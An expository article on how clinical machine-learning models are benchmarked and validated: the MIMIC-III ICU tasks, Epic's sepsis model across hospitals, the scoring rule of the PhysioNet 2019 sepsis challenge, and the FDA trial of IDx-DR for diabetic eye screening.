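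Their plain logistic regression matched or beat the best published model in 64% of the experiments, and gradient boosting did so in 82%. The patient groups differed slightly, and many of the original teams had predicted death only as a secondary test of a method built for another purpose. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute a high score to a new method when the choice of patients and measurements might explain it.

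### Four tasks on fixed patients

Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues made these decisions once in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (2019) and published the code, so anyone with access to MIMIC-III could produce the same dataset. They had released an early version in 2017. They kept patients aged 18 or over and dropped every hospital admission with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between units, which left 42,276 stays by 33,798 people. The models receive 17 measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, blood glucose and level of consciousness.

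The benchmark reserves 15% of the patients for the final test. Because the split is by patient, no patient's data appear in both the training and test sets, which avoids the leakage that inflated many heartbeat scores. Harutyunyan and colleagues set aside 15% of the training patients to tune their own models.

The scores below come from Harutyunyan and colleagues' own baselines.

| Task | Data the model may use | Time of prediction | Measure | Logistic regression | Best neural network |
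|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | First 48 hours in the ICU | Once, at 48 hours | AUROC | 0.848 | 0.870 |
| Decompensation, defined as death within 24 hours | Everything so far | Every hour from hour 4 | AUROC | 0.870 | 0.911 |
| Remaining time in the ICU | Everything so far | Every hour from hour 4 | Kappa | 0.402 | 0.451 |
| Which of 25 conditions the patient has | The whole stay | Once, at the end | Average AUROC | 0.739 | 0.776 |

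The model assigns each length of stay to one of ten ranges, from less than a day to more than two weeks. Kappa measures how closely these predictions agree with the actual lengths of stay, beyond the agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes near misses less than larger errors.

The neural networks are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a record hour by hour and carry a summary forward. Logistic regression cannot do this, so the team gave it 714 hand-designed inputs: six statistics, such as the maximum and the mean, for each of the 17 measurements over seven stretches of the stay. SAPS-II, an older bedside score, had an AUROC of only 0.777 for death in the hospital, but it uses just the first 24 hours of data, so the comparison favors the newer models.

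The mortality results show the value of comparing models on the same stays. The 95% interval for logistic regression runs from 0.828 to 0.868, and the interval for the best network runs from 0.852 to 0.887. Although these intervals overlap, both models were tested on the same 3,236 stays. The team resampled those stays with replacement 10,000 times, and the network scored higher than logistic regression in almost every sample.

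Two of the benchmark's standardized tasks have weaknesses. One is predicting decompensation, a rapid worsening of the patient's condition. MIMIC does not record this directly, so Harutyunyan and colleagues used death within 24 hours as a stand-in, conceding that this departs from the core meaning of the word. Under that definition, a patient whom the staff save after a collapse counts the same as one who never got worse. The fourth task uses billing codes as its answers. These codes carry no times, so the model identifies pneumonia from the record of a completed stay. That might help someone sort old records, but it cannot warn a doctor while the patient is still in the hospital.

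### One patient in the mortality task

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman enters the ICU with pneumonia at 10:00. A nurse records a heart rate of 112 at 10:10 and 104 at 10:50. The baseline networks work in one-hour steps and keep the last value in each, here 104. Nobody measures her blood pH until 15:20, so for the first five hours the networks receive a preset normal value of 7.4, with a marker showing that it is not a real measurement. The test result, 7.28, then fills the hours until the next test.

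At 10:00 on Wednesday, the network makes a single estimate of her risk of dying in the hospital, say 30%. She leaves the ICU on Thursday and dies nine days later on an ordinary ward. Because she died in the hospital, the reference answer is death, but it would have been survival if she had gone home and died the next day.

The task would have excluded her if she had died on Tuesday night, because her stay would have been shorter than 48 hours. The benchmark would also have excluded her if she had worsened on the ward and returned to the ICU, because her admission would then have included two ICU stays. A clinician might care more about a patient in either of these situations than about one the task includes.

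The AUROC then compares her 30% with the risks predicted for patients who survived. The test set has 374 stays that ended in death and 2,862 that did not. If her predicted risk is higher than that of 2,500 of the survivors, her score is 2,500 / 2,862, or 0.87, and the AUROC is the average of these scores over the 374 deaths. Whether 30% was a realistic risk doesn't affect the AUROC. The benchmark has no formal measure of calibration, although Harutyunyan and colleagues plotted predicted against observed risks and found that logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk of death.

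The 48-hour rule has a large effect on the score. When Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the early version of this benchmark, they got 45,493 stays, whereas the mortality task in the 2019 version has 21,139. Gradient boosting scored 0.94 on the larger group, compared with the 0.86 that the benchmark's developers had reported. Much of that gap probably comes from patients who died or left within the first two days, since their records nearly reveal the outcome. Johnson and colleagues seem to have missed an exclusion even though they were studying this problem.

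### Little progress by 2020

Harutyunyan and colleagues hoped to repeat the success of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs on which image recognition had improved rapidly. Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020), in *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*, checked whether this had happened. About 190 papers had cited the benchmark, but only 19 had tested models on exactly the same set-up. Others had altered the patient group, the data preparation, the split or the task, so their results could not be compared directly, which was the problem the benchmark was meant to solve.

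Including those in the original paper, this left about 200 models. Bellamy and colleagues plotted each paper's best score against the date and fitted a straight line for each task. None of the four slopes differed significantly from zero. On ImageNet, by contrast, the share of photographs whose correct label was among a model's top five guesses had risen from 73.8% to 98.7% in ten years.

The contrast is somewhat unfair. The MIMIC benchmark had existed for three years, not ten, and some of the 19 teams wanted a model that was easier to interpret rather than a higher score. A slope fitted to so few points could also miss a modest improvement. For mortality, the average AUROC across papers was 0.834 for logistic regression and 0.850 for standard LSTMs, and Bellamy and colleagues found no significant difference. The developers had found a significant difference for their best network, but they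 used a paired comparison, which is more likely to detect a difference than comparing averages from different papers. Even in the averages, the networks were significantly better at identifying conditions and predicting decompensation. The evidence is consistent with small gains from neural networks and then no further improvement.

Bellamy and colleagues are encouraged by results on the MIT-BIH database, where the top model had reached 99.5% accuracy on new patients. This is weaker support than it looks, because measuring accuracy over all beats makes any heartbeat model look better than it is.

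The plateau has several possible causes, which call for different remedies. The data may contain no more information about who will die. Nobody knows the best possible score for predicting deaths from two days of measurements, whereas researchers know roughly what accuracy is achievable on photographs because people can label them. The 17 inputs also leave out age, medication and blood lactate, and some of the included measurements are missing from most stays. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, found no value for height in 81% of the stays and none for capillary refill, a quick test of circulation, in 98%. If missing information is the cause, richer inputs should raise the score of even a simple model, as ECG measurements did for the decision trees in the emergency benchmark.

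A strong baseline can also make progress look small. The standard LSTM scored 0.855, which is 0.078 better than SAPS-II, the bedside score, but only 0.007 better than logistic regression with 714 inputs. A paper that compared the LSTM only with SAPS-II would have reported a much larger improvement.

Alternatively, the task may be a poor one. Whether a patient dies in the ICU depends partly on what doctors and relatives decide about continuing treatment. Bellamy and colleagues point out that a homeless person without social support and a grandparent with a family may have different chances of dying in the ICU from the same condition. Analyzing heart rates better would not remove that difference, and a model that learned the difference from other data might do harm.

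The test set for mortality is also small. It contains 374 deaths, so the interval around a score extends about 0.018 in each direction, and a real gain of 0.005 cannot be detected unless teams publish predictions for each patient. The small test set cannot be the whole explanation, because the slope was also flat for decompensation, where the intervals are much narrower. Bellamy and colleagues could not determine which of these causes was responsible. Their search ended in September 2020, so the finding does not cover later models.

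### Benchmarks after the plateau

Later projects changed the data preparation, the measure, the kind of model or the place where the test runs. Yet Another ICU Benchmark, or YAIB, makes data preparation part of the experiment. Its developers found that how a team prepares the data can matter more than the type of model it trains. This finding agrees with the 2017 reconstructions and weakens any ranking of models based on a single way of preparing the records.

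CAREBench, from 2025, measures something that the AUROC leaves out. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, argue that clinicians will not trust a risk score that jumps up and down without new evidence. Two models with similar AUROCs can behave very differently in this respect. The benchmark therefore takes pairs of moments no more than 10 minutes apart and averages

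|risk at time *t* − risk at time *t*′| / |*t* − *t*′|

over the hours around the prediction. Lower values mean a steadier score. There are six tasks from three public archives, among them sepsis, transfer from the emergency department to the ICU, and death in the hospital.

No model was best at everything. For predicting death in the hospital, the language model Qwen3-32B had the highest AUROC, 0.861, without any training on the task, but its instability was 0.304. Gradient boosting had an AUROC of 0.812 and an instability of 0.010. The language model's lead may come partly from extra information, because its input included the latest radiology report when there was one, while the tree-based models received no text.

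The steadiest model on this task, a small network that first forecasts the next events in the record, had an instability of 0.0001 and the lowest AUROC, 0.711. A program that gave every patient the same risk at all times would be perfectly steady, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. It also penalizes justified jumps in risk, because the formula has no term for new evidence. If a patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses, the predicted risk should rise within minutes. Even so, a hospital choosing between two models with equal AUROCs would want to know which one will repeatedly raise and withdraw alarms.

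*FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) compared six foundation models on the records of about 5.3 million patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York. Foundation models learn general patterns from large numbers of records, for instance by predicting the next event, before being adapted to a particular question. To see how much each model had already learned, the researchers left it unchanged and trained only a simple linear model on its output.

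The 14 tasks are to predict death in the hospital, readmission within 30 days, a stay of more than a week, and 11 diseases or acute events. The tasks and their evaluation address several complaints about the older benchmark. For each of the 11 conditions, the test includes only people already at risk, which makes the task harder and closer to a real clinical question. The definitions do not rely on billing codes alone, and the evaluation covers calibration and results for patient subgroups as well as the AUROC.

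The comparison has gaps. The tasks on death, readmission and length of stay require at least two years of earlier records, so they exclude people who are new to the hospital. Race is missing for 62% of patients, which limits checks for unequal performance. Pang and colleagues also tested whether models trained at Stanford would work at Columbia. They could test one model but not another, which represented the units of laboratory values in a way that did not match Columbia's data. A hospital that bought such a model would face the same obstacle before it could measure accuracy.

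In the EHR DREAM challenge, teams submitted their models as software and the organizers ran them inside a health system, so the records did not have to leave it. This makes a hidden test set possible. The MIMIC benchmark cannot have one, because anyone with access to the archive can build the test set, including the answers. Harutyunyan and colleagues can only encourage researchers to use it as rarely as possible.

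### One hospital in Boston

All the patients in the 2019 benchmark come from one teaching hospital, and the most recent left more than a decade ago. The hospital replaced its ICU information system in 2008, partway through the period the data cover. White patients account for about 71% of the stays in the mortality task. Testing a model on the benchmark cannot show whether it depends on these circumstances.

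Röösli and colleagues tested one of the MIMIC benchmark's LSTMs on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford from 2014 to 2019. The AUROC fell from 0.861 in Boston to 0.827, a fairly mild drop for a model that had not been trained on Stanford's data. Its calibration worsened more. It predicted that 7.0% of the Stanford patients would die, but 10.2% did.

The model appeared to do far worse on another measure, giving a risk above 50% to only 25.5% of the patients who died in Boston and 18.6% of those who died at Stanford. Röösli and colleagues treat this as a serious weakness that the AUROC had concealed. They are right that readers would not have guessed it from the benchmark, but the figure depends heavily on the threshold. When about one patient in ten dies, few will have a predicted risk above 50%, and a hospital would probably choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms. The same thing happened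 in CAREBench, where a random forest had an AUROC of 0.807 for death in the hospital but, at a threshold of 50%, flagged none of the patients who died. The benchmark's main omission is the level of risk at which a doctor would act.

The model also ranked Black patients less accurately than White patients at both hospitals. Only 354 of the Stanford stays were by Black patients, and about 33 of those ended in death, so the size of the gap there is uncertain. In Boston the model did worse for people on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, than for those with private insurance, but it showed no such difference at Stanford. Other teams had by then used the benchmark several dozen times, and Röösli and colleagues knew of none that had reported such checks. Their study covers only two hospitals, both wealthy academic centers, so it doesn't show how the model would do in a small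 community hospital.

Blagec and colleagues argued in 2022 that medical AI benchmarks largely fail to match what clinicians need. The mortality task is a fair example. Doctors in an ICU already know that their patients may die, and a single risk figure after 48 hours gives them no guidance on what to do differently. Röösli and colleagues accept that predicting mortality may not be clinically relevant in many settings, though they think it could help with triage when a hospital is overwhelmed, as in the covid-19 pandemic. The length-of-stay task has a clearer use, since hospitals could plan beds and shifts with it, but few teams have worked on it. Researchers seem to have favored predicting death because the archive records it clearly and everyone agrees on what it means.

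Harutyunyan and colleagues did not present their benchmark as a route into clinical use. They warn that data from a single record system may contain systematic biases, and they leave tests on other hospitals' data to future work. They also found that their best decompensation model, with an AUROC of 0.91, sometimes predicted a low risk for patients in the last hour of their lives. Röösli and colleagues want external validation and fairness checks before anyone adopts a model, even as a point of comparison, and they want clinicians and other users involved from the design stage onward. They also call for evaluating a model's downstream effects, which is impossible with archived records because the patients have already received their care.

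## Sepsis alerts tested by vendors, outsiders and a public challenge

A sepsis warning is more useful to a doctor than a predicted risk of death, because early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chance of survival. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and hundreds of hospitals there run software meant to detect it early. Vendors have tested such software on their customers' records, university teams have tested it on their own patients, and the organizers of a public challenge tested 88 models on records that no competitor could see.

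No single laboratory test establishes whether a patient has sepsis or when it began, so researchers infer both from medical records. They usually look for failing organs together with signs that a doctor suspected an infection, such as an order for antibiotics. The reference standard therefore depends partly on what doctors did, and it affects every score below.

### One model with scores from 0.47 to 0.87

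Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It is a logistic regression that Epic built on pooled data from three health care organizations. The model updates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

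*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalizations. Only about one in eight hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis.

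Epic disputed the study, arguing that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before it switches the model on, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

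The definition of sepsis determines which patients count as cases and which predictions count as early. Billing codes don't record when sepsis began, so a test based on them alone can credit a model for a high score that came after doctors had started treatment.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters. Using 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, they changed only the cutoff for predictions and kept the model, the patients and the definition of sepsis the same.

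| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to look for poor circulation, as signs of treatment. In 85% of the cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its apparent ability to predict sepsis came partly from doctors who had already recognized the problem.

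The figure of 0.47 probably makes the model look worse than it was. Kamran and colleagues used each stay's highest score in the period that counted, a method that *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) calls peak score evaluation. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within 5 hours, and the period that counted was often even shorter because treatment had begun, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. A score that fluctuates for days has many more chances to reach a high value, which could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the model contained some useful information. Fixed horizon evaluation avoids this by using each patient's score at a set time before onset, with a hypothetical onset time for patients without sepsis. The main finding does not depend on the last row of the table, because the first two rows already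 include results above and below everything Epic had reported.

The model's performance also depends on the hospital. In a later study of the same version at four US health systems, using one definition of sepsis, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 could therefore both be accurate for the same software, and a buyer who saw only one of them could not tell which would apply.

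### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a revised model that used gradient-boosted trees instead of logistic regression and let each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the first large outside test of the revision. It covered 227,091 hospital and emergency department encounters in four systems after each had switched to the new model. The researchers used a single definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

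| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | High scores per case of sepsis in the next 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 43 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Its performance also dropped little when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate. The AUROC at Michigan fell from 0.82 to 0.80, so the new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions.

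The thresholds vary more than the AUROC does. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and the AUROC would not have shown this. The last column is closer to what a nurse experiences. At Michigan, sepsis followed within four hours for one in every 69 scores above the threshold. A hospital can suppress repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but does not make an alert more likely to be right.

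The sensitivity of 60% also leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable during the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria in that hour before a count was available. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If those patients counted as missed, the sensitivity at Michigan would be about 42%. Many of them may have been so obviously ill that no alert was needed, but a hospital deciding how far to rely on the model should know they were excluded.

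A further problem is that the hospitals were already acting on the alerts. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and if the patient's organ function has also worsened, a false alarm is counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring, but all four systems had used the old model's alerts before the switch, so the comparison cannot detect an effect that both versions had on doctors. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

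### The 2019 challenge and its scoring rule

PhysioNet had meanwhile organized a direct comparison of sepsis models in the annual challenge it runs with the Computing in Cardiology conference. The organizers assembled 63,097 intensive care records from three US hospital systems, A, B and C. System A was the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data. They published 40,336 records from A and B for training and kept 22,761 from all three, including all the records from C, as a hidden test set. Each record had up to 40 variables for every hour in the ICU, and each model had to give a yes or no for sepsis every hour without using later data.

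Teams submitted their software, and the organizers ran it. During the competition, the organizers scored entries on only part of the hidden data. Each team then nominated one entry for the full test, so teams could not adjust their models to the final result.

The organizers thought that the AUROC was a poor measure of an alert's value because it ignores timing, so they devised a utility score. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019) set out the rule in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*. Let *h* be the time in hours relative to the onset of sepsis, so that *h* = −6 is six hours before. In a patient who develops sepsis, each hour scores as follows:

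alert, more than 12 hours before onset: −0.05

alert, from *h* = −12 to −6: (*h* + 12) / 6

alert, from *h* = −6 to 3: (3 − *h*) / 9

no alert, from *h* = −6 to 3: −2(*h* + 6) / 9

The reward for an alert thus rises to 1 at six hours before onset and falls to 0 at three hours after it. The penalty for silence grows from 0 to 2 over those same nine hours. All other hours score 0. In a patient who never develops sepsis, each hour with an alert costs 0.05 and silence costs nothing. The organizers add up all the hours for all the patients and rescale the total:

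normalized score = (total − total for never alerting) / (best possible total − total for never alerting)

A perfect model scores 1, one that never raises an alert scores 0, and one that does more harm than good by this measure scores below 0.

Consider an invented patient whose organ function worsens 48 hours after he enters the ICU. At hour 50 a doctor orders blood cultures, and at hour 52 a nurse starts intravenous antibiotics, which continue for four days. The rule dates the suspicion of infection to the earlier of the two treatment steps, hour 50. It then dates the onset of sepsis to the earlier of the suspicion and the organ damage, here hour 48, provided that the damage came no more than 24 hours before the suspicion or 12 hours after it. The patient's contribution to the total depends on when the model says yes:

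| Hours with an alert | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −10.0 |
| Hour 42 only | −9.0 |
| Hour 48 onward | −2.7 |
| Hour 42 onward | 5.0 |
| Hour 18 onward | 6.6 |
| Hour 36 onward | 7.5 |

Some of these results would surprise a nurse. A single alert at hour 42, the ideal moment, is worth almost nothing because the model loses points for each of the next nine hours without an alert, even though staff who responded to the first would not have needed another. A continuous alert earns more if it starts 30 hours before onset than if it starts at the ideal moment. False alarms also lose few points. Alerting for this patient from hour 42 onward scores 15 points more than never alerting, enough to offset 300 hours of false alarms in other patients.

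The entry that came sixth behaved as this arithmetic would suggest. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019) describe training the model to maximize the utility score. They also tested it as an alarm on patients from A and B whom they had held back from training. At the threshold with the best utility, it raised an alarm at some point for 45% of the patients who never developed sepsis. For those who did, the median first alarm came 27 hours before onset, far earlier than the challenge intended. They attribute this to the weights, which penalize a wrong answer at the hour of onset about 33 times as heavily as one more than 12 hours earlier. The model therefore does better by raising its scores for the whole stay. Few wards would tolerate such an alarm, although the rule's designers had tried to capture clinical value.

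### Results at the hidden hospital

The challenge drew 853 entries from 104 teams, and the organizers obtained a final result for 88 of the teams. Reyna and Clifford (2020) compared their scores in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*. The winning entry had a normalized score of 0.433 on hidden patients from hospital A and 0.434 on those from hospital B, but −0.123 at hospital C. The other four teams in the top five also had negative scores at C, between −0.042 and −0.156. By the challenge's measure, a program that never raised an alert would have done better at C than any of these five entries.

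If the organizers had used only A and B, they would have found nothing wrong. Testing on those systems amounted to internal validation, because the models had been trained on other patients from the same hospitals. A few weak entries did hold up at C, including one that scored 0.182 there but only 0.131 across the full test set.

The failure seems to be partly due to the alert thresholds. Entries with a high AUROC at A and B also tended to have one at C, whereas an entry's utility at A or B was almost unrelated to its utility at C. A model can rank patients about as well as other models do in a new hospital and still raise far too many alerts, because its threshold no longer suits the scores it produces there. This matches the range of thresholds in the four-system study of Epic's model. Some entries might therefore have had higher utility at C if their teams had been allowed to reset the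 threshold on a small sample from that hospital, but the challenge did not test this.

Reyna and Clifford tried combining the entries. At systems A and B, their program raised an alert when at least half the votes were in favor. At C, where they expected the models to do badly, it required all but one of the selected models to agree. The combination did better than any individual entry at each of the three systems, but only modestly, because the models tended to make the same mistakes at C, which limits what voting can correct.

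They also acknowledge that System C may differ so much in its patients and practices that no model trained only on A and B could have worked there. With only one hidden hospital, nobody can tell whether the models fail at most new hospitals or C is unusual. Testing on several hidden hospitals would have answered that question, and the four-system study shows how widely results can vary.

### FDA-authorized sepsis software

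In April 2024 the FDA authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, through the De Novo route for new kinds of device. The software combines vital signs and laboratory results, including blood proteins that rise during infection, to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours, and assigns the patient to one of four risk groups. It has a narrower intended use than Epic's model, covering only patients in the emergency department or hospital whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis and for whom the doctor has ordered a blood culture.

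That restriction alone means the published figures cannot be compared. Epic's model scores every adult, including many without an infection who are easy to rule out. It is harder to tell who has sepsis among patients who all look ill enough for a blood culture, so the better product could have a lower AUROC. The restriction has the opposite effect on positive predictive value, which rises with the share of patients who have sepsis.

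The two products are also meant for different points in care. Kamran and colleagues treated a blood culture order as a sign that the doctor had recognized the problem, and their strictest test ignored every prediction made after it. ImmunoScore is intended for use once that order has been placed. It is meant to help a doctor who already suspects sepsis, while the other product is meant to raise that suspicion, so a hospital might reasonably want both.

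A fair comparison would run both on the same patients from the moment of the blood culture, with the same definition of sepsis. Stored records would rarely be enough, because many hospitals do not routinely measure the blood proteins that ImmunoScore uses. Researchers would have to collect new samples, as they would for a laboratory test. The 40 variables in the 2019 challenge did not include those proteins, so the challenge could not have included ImmunoScore.

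Unlike Epic's early figures from its own customers, FDA authorization shows that a regulator has examined the evidence for a stated use. But authorized devices have not usually been tested at many sites. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere et al., 2022) cites a review of 130 AI devices that the FDA had permitted. Of these, 126 were evaluated retrospectively, and 93 had not been evaluated at more than one site. The review predates ImmunoScore, so it describes what buyers could generally expect at the time rather than the evidence for this product.

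### Repeated local tests and what they cost

The sepsis results are good evidence for Van Calster and colleagues' view that no prediction model is permanently validated, and for Youssef and colleagues' proposal that each hospital test a model repeatedly on its own patients. If a model's performance depends on where it is used, a ranking based on other hospitals' records may not help a buyer at all. For example, the winner of the 2019 challenge was a poor choice for system C.

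Sun and colleagues trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at three German hospitals and followed them in daily use. At the hospitals where they were trained, the models did almost as well in live use as on past records, with an average AUROC of 0.942 compared with 0.948. When models were applied to data from another of the hospitals, the average fell to 0.863. Eleven of the 14 authors had an interest in this result because they worked for the company that sells the software for training a separate model at each hospital. The study also took diagnoses from discharge codes, and the averages describe predictions at discharge, so the high scores are little evidence of early warning. The fall between hospitals is still hard to dismiss, because the challenge found a similar problem using a different measure and was not run to sell a product.

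Fine-tuning strengthens the case. All four systems in the 2026 study had adjusted Epic's model to their own patients, so in effect they were running four different models. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model performs without this adjustment. A central benchmark would have to test either the unadjusted version, which many hospitals would not use, or the method of adjustment.

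But a local test needs a task definition as much as a benchmark does. On Michigan's own records, the same model had an AUROC of 0.87, 0.62 or 0.47, depending on which predictions were counted. A hospital that chose its own rule could report any of these as its local validation. If it changed the rule the following year, it could not tell whether the model had deteriorated. Local testing ensures that the patients are the right ones, but the hospital must still make the choices about outcome and timing that made Epic's figures so hard to interpret.

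The 2026 study combined the two approaches. Each of the four health systems analyzed its own patients, and no patient data left the site, but all four used the same sepsis definition, sensitivity and time windows, much as in a shared benchmark. The researchers could therefore see that the model did worse at Michigan than in Cleveland and look for possible reasons, such as Michigan's larger share of cases that began after the patient had left the emergency department.

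The test is also harder to repeat once the alerts are in use, because they can influence the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. A hospital could avoid this by running the model silently for a while. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side but could not, because the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

A small hospital has few sepsis cases, and repeated testing splits them into even smaller samples. In the 2026 study, 3.3% of encounters met the criteria for sepsis. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would have about 165 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 7.5 percentage points. If it tested the model every quarter, each test would include about 41 cases and the margin would be 15 points. Sensitivity could then fall from 60% to 50% and the hospital could not distinguish the change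 from chance.

To test a sepsis tool, someone also has to extract the times of orders and laboratory results, program the definition of sepsis and check that the program reads the record correctly. At Michigan, a team of clinical analysts and engineers did the checking by hand. A small rural hospital may not have the staff that a large university hospital has for this work. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly switch on sepsis tools without testing them.

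Small hospitals could share the work by using the same definition and program and pooling their counts instead of their records. Twenty hospitals of this size would have about 820 cases a quarter, which would reduce the margin of error to about 3.4 points. That would be enough to detect a general decline after a software update, but not a failure at a single hospital, which would still have only its own 41 cases.

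## Diabetic eye screening, from separate trials to tests on the same patients

Eye-screening software is easier to compare than sepsis software, because researchers can run many products on the same stored photographs. Diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina at the back of the eye, is a leading cause of blindness in people of working age. Treatment works best early, so screening programs photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two. Human graders read the photographs and refer patients with serious damage to an eye clinic. Several companies now sell software that does some or all of the grading.

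### A trial with goals fixed in advance

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, made by the Iowa company IDx. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. The evidence came from an IDx-funded trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 US primary-care sites (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*).

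Staff at each site, none of whom had photographed an eye before, received four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, and the software checked their quality within seconds. If the pictures were not good enough after three attempts, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. The software then reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy.

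A certified photographer next took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes and a scan of retinal thickness. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. Patients counted as having the disease if they had macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina, or retinopathy that was more than mild. This reference standard is much stricter than an ordinary eye examination. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into patients' eyes had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale.

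IDx had discussed its performance goals, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, with the FDA beforehand. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept the results from the company until the end. Without such precautions, a company could set its goals just below results it had already seen, or move the software's threshold to whatever point made those results look best.

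The software detected 173 of the 198 people with the disease and gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 without it. The team had recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. The planned statistical analysis, which corrected the specificity for this extra recruitment, gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

Both figures exceed the goals, but the formal test was easier to pass. It required evidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The goals of 85% and 82.5% were the values under the alternative hypothesis, although they appear as performance thresholds in the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018). The 95% interval for sensitivity is 81.8% to 91.2%, which rules out 75% but not 84%. With 198 diseased patients, a system that found about 81% of them would also have passed the formal test for sensitivity.

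The trial also measured how often the software produced no result. Of the 852 people with a reference grade, 33 had pictures that it could not read after all the attempts, and 10 of those had the disease. The main results exclude these 33 people. If they all count as referrals, as the product's instructions specify when a retest fails, the sensitivity becomes 88.0% and the specificity 86.3%. If the 10 with the disease count as missed cases, the sensitivity is 83.2%. How they are counted matters less here than in many studies because only 4% of people were affected.

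An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a public set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about 10 points to the stricter reference standard, the novice photographers and a less selective group of patients. A buyer who had seen only the earlier figure would have expected the software to miss 3 of every 100 cases, but it missed about 13 in primary care.

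### Conditions for later products

With the authorization, the FDA created a new category of device and set conditions, known as special controls, for any later product in it. *Diagnostic Devices*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), lists these controls. Manufacturers must test their software under the expected conditions of use and report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals. They must also measure how results vary with the operator and camera, provide training, and describe the trial's patients and clinics on the label.

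IDx had studied that variation by having three operators photograph 24 people ten times each on two cameras. For 23 of them, every readable set of pictures gave the same result. The regulation therefore turned parts of one company's trial into requirements for its competitors. But it sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity and does not require companies to compare their product's accuracy with another's on the same patients.

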